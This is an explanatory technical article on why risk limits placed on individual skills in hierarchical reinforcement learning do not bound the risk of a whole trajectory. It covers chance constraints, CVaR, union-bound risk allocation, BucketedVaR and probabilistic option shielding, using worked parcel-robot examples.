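# Why risk limits on individual skills do not bound the risk of a whole trajectory in hierarchical reinforcement learning

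## Skills, managers and the kinds of risk limit placed on them

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour at more than one timescale. Low-level skills, such as opening a door or driving down a corridor, each run for many time steps. A high-level manager decides which skill to run next. Engineers often put the safety requirement inside each skill, for instance by capping the probability that one execution ends in a collision. But people care about the harm over the whole episode, across every skill the manager calls. Whether caps on the skills limit the risk over the whole episode depends a good deal on how the caps are worded.

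### Options and the manager

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward at every step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, using a discount factor γ to make later rewards count for less. Harm can be represented as negative reward or as a separate cost, and in both cases a bad outcome has a positive loss.

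Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added skills to this model and called them options. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The start set I contains the states where the option may begin, the policy π picks actions while it runs, and the stopping rule β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. Their door-opening option has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, stops once the door is open, and may start only where there is a door. A mobile robot's docking routine needs a policy only for states where the charger is within sight.

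Consider a robot that carries parcels around an office building, with five skills in its library.

| Skill | May start when | Stops when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | a parcel is within reach | the gripper holds the parcel | drops the parcel |
| Corridor | the robot is in a corridor | it reaches a door, a lift or a desk | hits a pedestrian |
| Doorway | an open door is ahead | the robot is through | hits the frame or a person |
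| Lift | the robot faces the lift | it is out on the right floor | blocks the lift door |
| Hand over | the recipient is within reach | the parcel has left the gripper | drops the parcel |

The manager is a policy over these skills. It picks one, the skill runs until its stopping rule ends it, and the manager picks again. An ordinary delivery might take ten calls: pick up, corridor, doorway, corridor, lift, corridor, doorway, corridor, doorway, hand over. The number of calls is n, so n = 10 here.

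Each of the manager's decisions lasts a random number of steps. Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, which is an MDP whose actions take variable time. The distribution of an option's end state, duration and accumulated reward depends only on the option and the state in which it starts. So if the state records everything that matters, such as how firmly the gripper holds the parcel, the doorway skill has the same collision probability each time it starts from a given state, whatever the robot did before. But the earlier skills determine which state the doorway skill starts from.

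### Training everything from one return

An engineer can write skills by hand, or let the system learn them. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, gave the method on which several risk-averse variants build. It starts from a single quantity, the expected discounted return of the whole run from a start state $s_0$ and a first option $\omega_0$:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0,\omega_0\Big].$$

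This number depends on the manager, the policies inside the skills and the stopping rules. A later paper, *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), makes the division explicit by giving each of the three its own parameters.

Training works step by step. The robot takes an action inside the current skill ω and arrives in a state s′. The value of arriving there is a blend of carrying on and handing back to the manager:

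$$U(\omega,s') = (1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,Q(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V(s'),$$

where Q(s′,ω) is the value of continuing with ω and V(s′) the value of letting the manager choose afresh. The algorithm then computes the temporal-difference error, or TD error, δ: the reward plus the discounted value of the state reached, minus the value predicted before the step. It uses δ to correct its value estimates, and it uses those estimates to shift the skill's policy towards actions that lead to higher return.

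The stopping rule changes according to the advantage Q(s′,ω) − V(s′). The update makes the current skill less likely to stop if it is worth more than what the manager would pick on average, and more likely to stop if it is worth less. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) restates the rule with the same interpretation, so the architecture is still in use. Bacon and colleagues left open how the manager learns, but their prototype uses a form of Q-learning that updates the values of the skills after every step.

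In this design, the return is measured over the whole run. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with older methods, in which each skill optimises its own reward and ignores the effect on everything else. A risk limit computed inside one skill also ignores that effect. Bacon and colleagues remark that a designer can add any differentiable term to the objective, and a risk penalty is such a term. They also assume that every skill can start in every state, so the start set rules nothing out and the next skill may start wherever the last one stops. In their experiment on a grid of four rooms, the learned skills tended to stop near the doorways without being programmed to, so where skills begin and end depends partly on training.

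### Why designers want limits on single skills

Skills are attractive for the same reason as software libraries: they can be reused. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes modularity as the ability to reuse the solution to a subtask without caring how it works inside. It compares this to code, where programmers can update and debug a module without thinking about the whole program, and lists the transfer of skills to new tasks among the main benefits of hierarchy.

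A risk figure for each skill would extend this to safety. A team could test the doorway skill a few thousand times on a row of doors, certify it, and ship it to customers whose managers have not been written yet. Testing whole runs is far more work. Filling ten slots from five skills allows up to 5^10, or about 9.8 million, sequences (though start sets rule out many of them), and a new manager or a sixth skill would require more testing. I think this is a good reason to want per-skill limits that together limit the risk of a whole run.

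### Three ways to limit risk

A per-skill limit is a constraint or penalty computed over one execution of one skill. Suppose the doorway skill causes no loss in 96 of 100 runs, scuffs the parcel in 3 at a cost of €10 each, and hits the frame or a person in 1 at a cost of €100. Let L be the loss in one run.

A chance constraint caps the probability that a safety condition fails:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \le q.$$

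If a violation means a collision, the doorway skill meets q = 0.01 exactly. The cap does not depend on how bad the collision is, and it differs from a cap on expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets costs for safe and unsafe states so that, without discounting, a limit on expected total cost is equivalent to a limit of q on the expected value of N, the number of unsafe steps. This limit implies the chance constraint, because the probability that N is at least 1 cannot exceed the mean of N. The chance constraint does not imply the limit, however. A robot that spends ten steps pressed against a door frame in one run out of 100 has a violation probability of 0.01, which meets the constraint, but an expected count of 0.1, which exceeds the limit.

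Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks at the size of the bad outcomes. It needs value at risk first, the loss exceeded with probability at most ε:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\min\{z : \mathbb{P}(L>z)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

CVaR is the mean loss in the worst fraction ε of outcomes. For a continuous loss distribution that is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,L \mid L\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(L)\,],$$

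and Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that the same number comes out of a minimisation, which is much easier to train on:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A minimising ν is the VaR.

For the doorway skill with ε = 0.05, only 4% of runs cost anything, so the VaR is zero. The worst 5% of runs are the 1% with a collision, the 3% with a scuff and another 1% in which nothing happened, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 100 + 0.03 × 10 + 0.01 × 0)/0.05 = €26. The minimisation form gives the same result, with a value of 1.30/0.05 = 26 at ν = 0, compared with 28 at ν = 10. The conditional-mean formula gives only €1.30, the average over all runs, because every run has a loss of at least zero. Discrete losses like these require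 the minimisation form, or a tail that contains exactly a fraction ε of the runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev's follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to them.

*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) shows how much VaR can miss with an insurance example. An uninsured driver has a 7.5% chance of losing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of losing $10,000. At the 5% level, the VaR is $2,500 and the CVaR is $3,250. If the rare accident costs $1,000,000 instead, the VaR is still $2,500, but the CVaR rises to $102,250. CVaR is never below VaR, so a limit CVaR ≤ c also guarantees that the loss exceeds c with probability at most ε.

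A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the spread from the objective:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R]-\psi\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

with R the return and ψ a weight the designer picks. The doorway loss has a variance of about 101. Variance treats surprises in both directions alike, so, as Petrik and Ghavamzadeh note, it punishes unexpectedly good outcomes too. It is also blind to the average: a skill that lost €100 on every run would have a variance of zero.

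### Constraints, penalties and start states

Under a constraint, the learner maximises return among policies whose risk is at most c, whereas a penalty lets it accept more risk if the extra return is large enough. Suppose the robot can take a door fast, for a return of 20 and a variance of 101, or slowly, for a return of 5 and a variance of 10. With ψ = 0.1 the penalised scores are 9.9 and 4, so the robot goes fast. A constraint of Var ≤ 50 would have made it go slowly. The penalty discourages variance, but ψ alone does not determine how much remains.

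The two look alike inside the training code, which is one reason people run them together. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, turn a CVaR constraint into the objective

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_{\theta,\nu}\; V(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(H(\theta,\nu)-c\big),$$

where θ holds the policy's parameters, V is expected cost and H is the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev minimum. That is a penalty with an adjustable weight: the algorithm raises λ as long as the risk exceeds c. By contrast, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, keep the weight ψ fixed and penalise the variance of the TD error at the first state and skill. They say that one can also read their objective as a constrained problem, but a fixed ψ comes with no stated level c that the trained skill must meet.

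Chow and colleagues also limit the cumulative cost of a whole run from one fixed start state. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does the same, constraining the CVaR of cost over an entire episode. A skill instead starts wherever the previous one stopped, so a limit on it has to specify which start states it covers.

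An average-start limit bounds a skill's risk averaged over the start states used in training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the common constraint on expected cost in this form, with an expectation over an initial-state distribution. An every-start limit bounds the risk from each permitted start state, whatever happened before. Suppose the robot approached the door straight on in 90% of its training runs and at an angle in the other 10%, and that it collides in 0.5% of the straight approaches and 5.5% of the angled ones. Its average collision risk is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, so the skill meets an average-start limit of q = 0.01, but the lowest every-start limit it can meet is 0.055.

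With CVaR the gap can be wider, and there is more than one way to average. If only collisions count, at €100 each, and ε = 0.05, the CVaR is €10 from a straight approach and €100 from an angled one. Averaging these two CVaRs by their training weights gives €19, while pooling all the runs and taking one CVaR gives €20. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) averages the CVaRs of the start states, and calls this more cautious than averaging the random outcomes first and then taking a CVaR. Neither figure bounds the CVaR from an angled approach.

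### What it would mean to bound the trajectory

Suppose now that every skill in the library really does meet its limit, with no estimation error. Jain and colleagues expect safe skills to add up to risk-averse behaviour overall. The exact question is what number, computed from the per-skill limit and the number of calls n, the risk of the whole run cannot exceed, whichever manager does the calling. (The risk of the run itself needs a definition too, since one can measure it once on the total loss or backwards, skill by skill.)

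A limit on each skill sometimes holds at the same value for the whole trajectory. For example, if no skill ever drives the robot faster than 1 metre per second, the robot never exceeds that speed, however many skills it runs in sequence.

Some per-skill limits do imply a limit on the whole trajectory, though a looser one. If each skill has an expected loss of at most €1.30 from every start state, ten calls have an expected loss of at most €13. The robot's operator decides whether €13 is acceptable. This calculation requires a cap on n, the number of skill calls, because the per-skill limit gives no finite bound on the total expected loss if the manager can call skills indefinitely.

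Sometimes a limit on a skill gives no bound on the trajectory's risk better than the trivial bound of 1. An average-start limit of 1% allows a skill to collide every time it starts from a particular state, if that state made up 1% of the training runs. A manager written later for a building where every route leads through that state would crash at the first doorway, even though the skill had met its limit.

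## How small violation probabilities accumulate over a sequence of skills

Suppose every skill in the parcel robot's library meets an every-start limit of q = 1% on collisions. A delivery counts as a violation if at least one of its calls has a collision. The chain rule of probability writes the chance that all n calls go well as a product of conditional chances:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no violation})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{P}(\text{call } i \text{ safe}\mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i-1 \text{ safe}).$$

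The every-start limit covers every state in which the earlier calls may leave the robot, so no mixture of those states has a collision probability above q. Each factor in the product is therefore at least 1 − q, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation})\le 1-(1-q)^n\le nq.$$

If every call has a risk of exactly q wherever it starts, the first inequality is an equality, so no bound based only on q and n can be tighter. The simpler bound nq is close to the first bound when nq is small.

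| Calls (q = 1%) | 1 − (1 − q)^n | nq |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 30% |
| 69 | 50.0% | 69% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a collision over 100 calls needs a per-skill limit of 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%, which is about twenty times stricter than 1%. If the doorway skill never fails in 299 runs from one start state, its failure rate from that state is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% with the same confidence takes about 6,000 runs without a failure, or about twenty times as many.

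### Marginal probabilities and shared causes

Often an engineer knows less than this. Delivery logs might show how often the third call ends in a collision, averaged over everything that can happen before it. This is a marginal probability, p₃. Marginal probabilities leave the risk of the whole run open within a range:

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;\mathbb{P}(\text{violation})\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

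With ten calls at 1% each, the delivery's risk is somewhere between 1% and 10%.

When collisions share a cause, the probability of at least one during a delivery can be as low as the 1% probability for a single skill call. Suppose the robot makes ten calls per delivery and starts 1% of deliveries with a smeared depth camera. It hits something on every call if the camera is smeared and never otherwise. Each call then has a 1% marginal probability of a collision, and so does the delivery. The expected number of collisions is 0.1 per delivery, the same as for ten independent risks of 1%, but here all ten happen in the same delivery. These skills would fail a 1% limit that applied from every starting state, because the smear is part of the state and makes a collision certain.

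The risk reaches 10% if no delivery has two collisions, because each call's collisions then happen in a different 1% of deliveries. When the tenth call begins, 91% of deliveries are still free of collisions. The tenth call's collisions, which make up 1% of all deliveries, must all occur in that 91%, so the risk for those deliveries is one in 91, or about 1.1%. An every-start limit of 1% rules this out, so its bound is 9.6% rather than 10%.

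### When the manager decides how many calls to make

A manager may retry a failed pick-up or take a detour, so the number of calls is a random number N that depends on how the delivery goes. The every-start limit still gives a bound. The manager decides whether to make call i before the call starts, so the probability that call i takes place and ends in a violation is at most q·P(N ≥ i). Adding these up gives

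$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation})\;\le\;\sum_{i\ge 1} q\,\mathbb{P}(N\ge i)\;=\;q\,\mathbb{E}[N],$$

because the probabilities of reaching at least i calls add up to the mean number of calls. If half of all deliveries take 5 calls and half take 35, the mean is 20 and the bound is 20%. (The true figure is 17.3% if each call has a risk of exactly 1% and the length of the delivery is fixed in advance.)

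Replacing n with E[N] in the sharper formula does not give a valid bound. Suppose the robot makes up to 100 calls, each with a collision risk of exactly 1%, and stops after its first collision. The chance of a collision is 63.4%, as before. The robot makes 63.4 calls on average, so q·E[N] is also 63.4%. The sharper formula gives 1 − 0.99^63.4, or 47.1%, which is too low.

The team that certifies a doorway skill cannot know E[N], because that value depends on the manager. If the manager can retry indefinitely, the bound may be no better than 1.

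The derivation bounds the expected number of violations, which planners also use because it is a sum over time. A Tech Briefs article describes how Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata, in work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replaced a limit on the probability of mission failure with a limit on an expected sum of indicators, each equal to 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise. They then moved the limit into the cost function with a multiplier, so that ordinary dynamic programming could solve the problem. The probability of at least one failure is harder to handle this way, because whether a new failure matters depends on whether one has already happened.

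### The same behaviour, cut into different skills

If the designer divides 100 time steps of driving into ten skills of ten steps each, a limit of q = 1% per skill keeps the risk of the whole drive to at most 9.6%. If every step is its own skill, the same limit allows a risk of up to 63.4%. To keep the 9.6% bound, each one-step skill would need a limit of about 0.1%.

Splitting a skill can also make it meet a risk limit that it exceeded as a whole. A doorway skill with a 1.99% collision risk exceeds a 1% limit. If the skill is split at the door frame into "approach" and "pass through", each with a 1% risk, both halves meet the limit, although the robot moves exactly as it did before. In the option-critic architecture, training changes the rules for when each skill stops, so the number of skill calls in a delivery can change while q stays the same.

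A risk limit that scales with a skill's duration avoids this. Let r be the risk allowed per time step, and allow a skill of fixed length k a risk of 1 − (1 − r)^k. The probabilities of staying safe then multiply to (1 − r)^T over T steps, however the trajectory is divided into skills.

Motion planners face a related problem when they check for collisions at separate instants and add up the probabilities. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) points out that the total depends on how finely the planner divides time. The sum is too low if the checks are so far apart that the robot can clip a corner between them, and too high if they are so close together that one collision is counted many times. If a robot spends ten steps against a door frame in one run out of 100, the sum is 10%, though only 1% of runs have a collision. Checking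 twice as often would raise the sum to 20%.

Their remedy is to count, for each interval, only the probability that the run's first collision begins in it. A run has at most one first collision, so these events cannot overlap and their probabilities add exactly. The same method works for skills. The probabilities that the first violation happens in call 1, in call 2, and so on add up to the trajectory's violation probability, however the designer divides the behaviour. But the chance that the first violation happens in call 7 depends on the six calls before it, so nobody can measure it by testing one skill alone.

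### Why VaR limits do not add up

A limit on a skill's value at risk (VaR) is equivalent to a chance constraint, because the VaR is at most c exactly when the skill's loss exceeds c with probability at most ε.

Suppose two skills each lose €100 with probability 4%, independently, and otherwise lose nothing. At ε = 5%, each has a VaR of zero. If they run one after the other, they lose something with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, and lose €200 with probability 0.16%. Since 7.84% is more than 5%, the VaR of their total loss is €100. For ten such skills, the VaR is €200.

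If the rare loss were €1 million, each skill's VaR would still be zero, but the VaR of the total would be €1 million. So a VaR limit on each skill does not bound the VaR of the total at the same tail fraction, though it does at a larger one. If each of n skills loses more than c with probability at most ε, the total loss exceeds nc with probability at most nε. For the two skills, the 10% VaR of the total is therefore at most zero. CVaR does give a bound at the same tail fraction, because the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the skills' CVaRs.

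### Dividing a limit on the whole run

All these bounds start from a limit on the skill and work up to the trajectory. Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, go the other way. They start from a limit on the whole run and divide it into shares, which they call risk allocation. If the shares $q_1,\dots,q_n$ add up to at most $q_{\text{run}}$, and the probability of violating constraint i is at most $q_i$, then

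$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any violation})\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{P}(\text{violation } i)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\le q_{\text{run}}.$$

The first step is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. It holds however the violations depend on each other.

The shares need not be equal. For a ten-call delivery with a 5% limit, the operator could allow 1% for each of the three doorways, 0.25% for each of the four corridors, and 1% for the pick-up, lift and hand-over together. This would let a doorway skill with adjustable speed go a little faster, which may be useful if time saved at doors matters more than time saved in corridors.

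In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) explain the benefit of dividing risk unevenly with a racing car that may hit the wall with probability at most 0.1%. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where it shortens the path, and stays well away on the straights. The planner works with linear dynamics and Gaussian disturbances, so each point's share of the 0.1% translates into a safety margin. Suppose the risk is divided among ten points. Equal shares of 0.01% require a margin of 3.72 standard deviations at each. If the corner gets 0.091% and the other nine points get 0.001% each, the corner margin falls to 3.12 and the others rise to 4.26.

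The upper stage of the 2008 algorithm chooses the shares, and the lower stage computes the best control sequence for them. The algorithm repeats both stages to improve the allocation. Ono and Williams tested it on depth planning for an autonomous underwater vehicle and reported large savings in computation and plans closer to the optimum than those of earlier methods. Risk allocation is still in use. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality and chooses the shares while the system runs. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* extends the method to several agents that share one limit and divides the risk among them with a market-based algorithm.

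The union bound overestimates risk when violations overlap. Ono and colleagues compare the risk limit with the true failure probability when every constraint uses its full share of the limit. The two are equal if violations never coincide, but if ten constraints always fail together, the true probability is a tenth of the limit. For independent violations and a limit of 1%, they give a true probability of roughly 0.99% (the exact value is at least 0.995%).

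Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Ono and colleagues expect little overlap in most real problems, since a collision at one time step does not usually imply collisions at others. Frey and colleagues say the bound can be severely conservative because it ignores the correlation between adjacent time steps. The disagreement is mostly about the length of a step. A robot touching a wall now is probably still touching it a tenth of a second later, but it has usually moved away by the time the next skill is running. The overlap between skills should therefore be small unless the violations share a cause, such as the smeared camera.

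Every-start limits also let a manager allocate risk as it goes. The manager starts with a risk budget of 5%, subtracts each skill's limit before calling it, and refuses any call whose limit exceeds what remains. The chance of a violation then stays within 5% even if the manager picks each skill in response to what has just happened. With skills certified at 1%, however, the budget is used up after five calls, halfway through an ordinary delivery.

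### BucketedVaR

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) use a split budget to decide which skills to chain together. They represent the possible routes as a graph in which each edge is an agent, such as a language model or a trained controller, and each path from start to finish is a sequence of agents that completes the task. In their experiments, every agent is a controller that takes over where the last one stopped, so each agent acts as a skill.

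The loss of a path is the *maximum* of the losses along it. For a drone, the loss of one agent might be the negative of its smallest distance to an obstacle, so the loss of the path is the negative of the smallest distance over the whole flight. Taking the maximum suits safety margins but not repair costs, which add up. The aim is to find the path with the lowest VaR at tail fraction ε.

The maximum exceeds a value z only if at least one agent's loss does. So if the agents' tail fractions $\varepsilon_i$ add up to ε, the union bound gives

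$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon\big(\max_i L_i\big)\le\max_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\varepsilon_i}(L_i).$$

The bound depends on how the total tail budget is divided between the agents. Suppose the first of two agents has a VaR of 40 at a tail fraction of 2%, 30 at 5% and 20 at 8%, and the second has 20, 12 and 8. With a total budget of 10%, equal shares give a bound of 30. Giving 8% to the first agent and 2% to the second lowers it to 20.

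The BucketedVaR algorithm searches over paths and divisions together, using dynamic programming:

1. It cuts the budget ε into d equal parts, so the possible partial budgets are 0, ε/d, 2ε/d and so on up to ε.
2. It works through the points of the graph in order, reaching each one only after all the points that lead to it.
3. At each point, and for each partial budget b, it tries every agent that leads there, together with every amount b′ ≤ b that the path could have spent before that agent.
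4. It runs the agent from a stored set of m states in which the best path so far ended. From the resulting losses it estimates the agent's VaR at the tail fraction that remains, b − b′.
5. It takes the larger of this estimate and the bound stored for the earlier part of the path. Of all the combinations it has tried, it keeps the one with the smallest result, along with its path and the m new end states.

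The answer is the entry for the final point with the full budget. If the graph has g points, the running time grows with m(d + 1)²g², while the number of paths can grow exponentially.

In step 4, the algorithm tests each agent from the states where its predecessors leave it, not from the start states of its own training. The estimate therefore applies only to that agent at that position in that path, so a new path needs new samples.

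Shabadi and Alur prove two results, which need different assumptions. The union bound makes the estimate a safe one, and this requires no independence. With a finite number of samples there is some slack: with probability at least 1 − η, the reported value is no lower than the (1 − ε − slack) quantile of the path's loss, where

$$\text{slack}=g\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2(d+1)^2g^2}{\eta}}.$$

The slack is large at the sample sizes used in the experiments. For a test graph with 13 points, 10,000 samples, 100 budget parts and 95% confidence, the formula gives a slack of 0.39, so for ε = 10% the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is above the 51% quantile. Reducing the slack to one percentage point would take about 15 million samples. The evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from the experiments.

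The other result, that the estimate is not much too high, does assume that the agents' losses are independent. In the limit of many samples and many budget parts, the reported value is at most the (1 − ε + ε²/2) quantile of the best path's loss. For ε = 10%, that is the 90.5% quantile, so the union bound raises the quantile level by at most half a percentage point. The increase is small for the same reason that the gap between 1 − (1 − q)^n and nq is small.

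Shabadi and Alur tested their algorithm, BucketedVaR, on four simulated tasks with 10,000 samples each. In 16-Rooms, a point mass crosses a grid of rooms along one of 16 paths, each with eight agents. DroneNav is a version of 16-Rooms with obstacles of different sizes. In Fetch, a robot arm picks up and moves an object. In BoxRelay, a player carries boxes, and the loss is the time spent holding one. BucketedVaR chose the same path as a baseline that sampled every path separately. The table shows how many of 10,000 fresh runs stayed below the VaR that Shabadi and Alur estimated.

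| Task | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | 79.6% | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| 16-Rooms | 82.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Fetch | 80.5% | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| BoxRelay | 81.8% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

The estimates are mostly slightly conservative, as expected from a union bound. They remained tight when Shabadi and Alur lengthened the 16-Rooms path to 40 agents by repeating it with independent runs. Dividing the budget into too few parts gave poor estimates for 16-Rooms, where eight agents share the budget.

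Shabadi and Alur argue that it is reasonable to treat losses as independent when they measure behaviour rather than task success. This is doubtful for physical skills. A robot that leaves the corridor too close to the wall has already had a near miss and is badly placed for the doorway. In BoxRelay, some losses are dependent by construction because an agent's loss includes the time the previous agent spent carrying the same box. The estimates for that task are still good, so some dependence does little harm.

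One test of how correlation between agents' losses affects the risk estimate used an artificial path with losses $L_i=\rho C+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,X_i$, where C is a Gaussian variable shared by all the agents and each $X_i$ belongs to one agent. The estimates were reasonable up to ρ = 0.5 and broke down at ρ = 1. The correlation between two agents' losses is ρ², so the test supports the method up to a correlation of 0.25. At ρ = 1 all the losses are identical. If ten agents split a 10% risk budget equally, each gets 1%, and the method estimates the path's 90% quantile as 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, when it is actually 1.28. The estimate is still safe because it is too high, but it could lead the planner to reject a good path.

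### Probabilistic Option Shielding

A shield is a mechanism that blocks unsafe choices, or makes them less likely, while a system learns. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply one to the manager's choice of skill. They build on an earlier method in which a short program of safety rules takes sensor readings and computes the probability p(s, a) that action a is safe in state s. That method usually looks only one step ahead. The new one estimates the probability S(s, ω) that a whole option ω, started in state s, runs to its end without a violation:

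$$S(s,\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\Big[p(s,a)\,\big(\beta_\omega(s')+(1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,S(s',\omega)\big)\Big].$$

The factor p(s, a) is the probability that the first step is safe. The option then either stops in the new state s′, with probability β, and nothing more can go wrong within it, or continues, and the remaining steps must also be safe. Expanding the formula step by step gives the chain-rule product again, applied to the steps inside one option. For example, three steps with safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 give an overall safety probability of about 0.96. For an option that lasts one step, the formula reduces to p(s, a), so the older method is a special case.

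If the option always stops within some fixed number of steps K, the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side K times to any initial guess gives this solution, because by then every possible run has ended and the guess no longer affects the result. In practice the system has no model of the environment, so it learns S from experience. After each step it moves its estimate towards p(s, a) times the bracket, evaluated at the state it reached.

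S does not depend on the manager, so a team can train the estimator on data from any manager and reuse it with another. S is also more informative than a single certified number because it gives a separate risk for each start state. But the recursion counts an option as fully successful as soon as it stops safely, even if every next option from that state is dangerous.

The shield multiplies the manager's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid. The agent must reach a goal. In half of the episodes, it is school time and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The large map also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On the smaller, stochastic map, the agent repeats its previous action with probability 0.3 at each step, so braking late may fail. Each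 of the four options drives the agent to the next intersection in one compass direction. The safety rules are correct and the sensors have no noise.

All the methods train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The baselines are:

- plain PPO on single actions
- PPO with the one-step shield
- PPO on options without a shield
- PPO on options with a penalty in the reward for each violation
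- PPO on options with a constraint on expected cost, enforced by an adjustable multiplier

Each ran for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

On the large map, only unshielded options and options with the cost constraint reliably learned to reach the goal among the baselines. When the estimator learned alongside the policy, option shielding had 87% fewer violations than unshielded options and 83% fewer than constrained options. When the estimator was trained beforehand, violations were close to zero. On the stochastic map, option shielding had 80% fewer violations than constrained options when the estimator learned alongside the policy, and 99% fewer when it was trained beforehand. Compared with the one-step shield, the reductions were 75% and 98%, which suggests that looking ahead to the end of the option helps when the agent cannot always stop in time.

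These are counts of violations during training, and Ascari and colleagues set no limit on the probability that a run contains a violation. The reweighting rule could not enforce such a limit. Suppose the manager is equally likely to choose either of two options, with safety 0.6 and 0.5. Without a shield, the call fails 45% of the time. The shield changes the choice probabilities to 54.5% and 45.5%, and the call still fails 44.5% of the time. In general, reweighting raises the average safety of the chosen option by the variance of the options' safety divided by its mean. This improvement is large if one option is safe and the other is nearly certain to fail, but zero if all the options are equally dangerous.

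The shield also changes very little when all the options are fairly safe, which is when accumulation is easiest to overlook. If two options have safety probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the probability of at least one violation in ten consecutive calls is 14.0% with or without the shield. Training can still move the policy towards safer options, because a violation in LogiCity ends the episode without a reward.

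A hard safety threshold would cap the risk of a run with a fixed number of calls. Suppose the manager may choose only options whose estimated probability of avoiding a violation from the current state is at least 0.99. If the estimates are exact, each call has at most a 1% chance of a violation, whatever state it starts in, and a run of ten calls has at most a 9.6% chance of at least one violation. However, in some states no option may qualify, and the robot then needs a safe fallback.

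## Why a skill's limit depends on the states it starts from

When every skill meets an every-start limit, a delivery is riskier than a single call only because the robot makes many calls. With an average-start limit, one call can be enough. Suppose the robot faces the door squarely in 99% of the doorway skill's training starts, and the skill fails with probability 0.1% from there. In the other 1%, the robot comes out of a side passage at a sharp angle, and the skill fails half the time. The average failure probability is

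$$0.99\times 0.1\% + 0.01\times 50\% = 0.599\%,$$

which is inside a limit of 1%. But a manager that sends every delivery through the side passage has a 50% chance of failure at the door.

A much smaller change also makes the skill exceed its limit. If a fraction x of calls start at a sharp angle, the failure probability is 0.1% + x × 49.9%. This exceeds 1% if x rises from 1%, its value in training, to just over 1.8%.

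An average-start limit does give a bound if the manager's start states stay close to those in training. Let f(s) be the failure probability from start state s. If no start state is more than κ times as common under the new manager as it was in training, then

$$\sum_s \mu_{\text{new}}(s)\,f(s)\;\le\;\kappa\sum_s \mu_{\text{train}}(s)\,f(s)\;\le\;\kappa q,$$

where $\mu_{\text{train}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the two distributions of start states. With q = 1%, the bound is below 1 only if κ is below 100. A manager that always uses the side passage makes those starts 100 times as common, so the limit gives no useful bound. If a start state never occurred in training, no finite κ covers it. Like the mean number of calls, κ depends on the manager, so the team that certifies the skill cannot know it.

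Testing from the training starts is unlikely to establish how risky the skill is from the side passage. A test of 300 runs includes about three from there, and there is a 22% chance that the test contains no failure from there.

### How a manager ends up at the bad starts

A manager can learn to prefer the side passage because it earns more reward. Suppose a delivery earns 20 and each minute subtracts 1. The main corridor takes 8 minutes, for a return of 12, and the side passage takes 3, for a return of 17. If the designer has left collisions out of the manager's reward because the doorway skill already has a limit, training raises the probability that the manager chooses the side passage.

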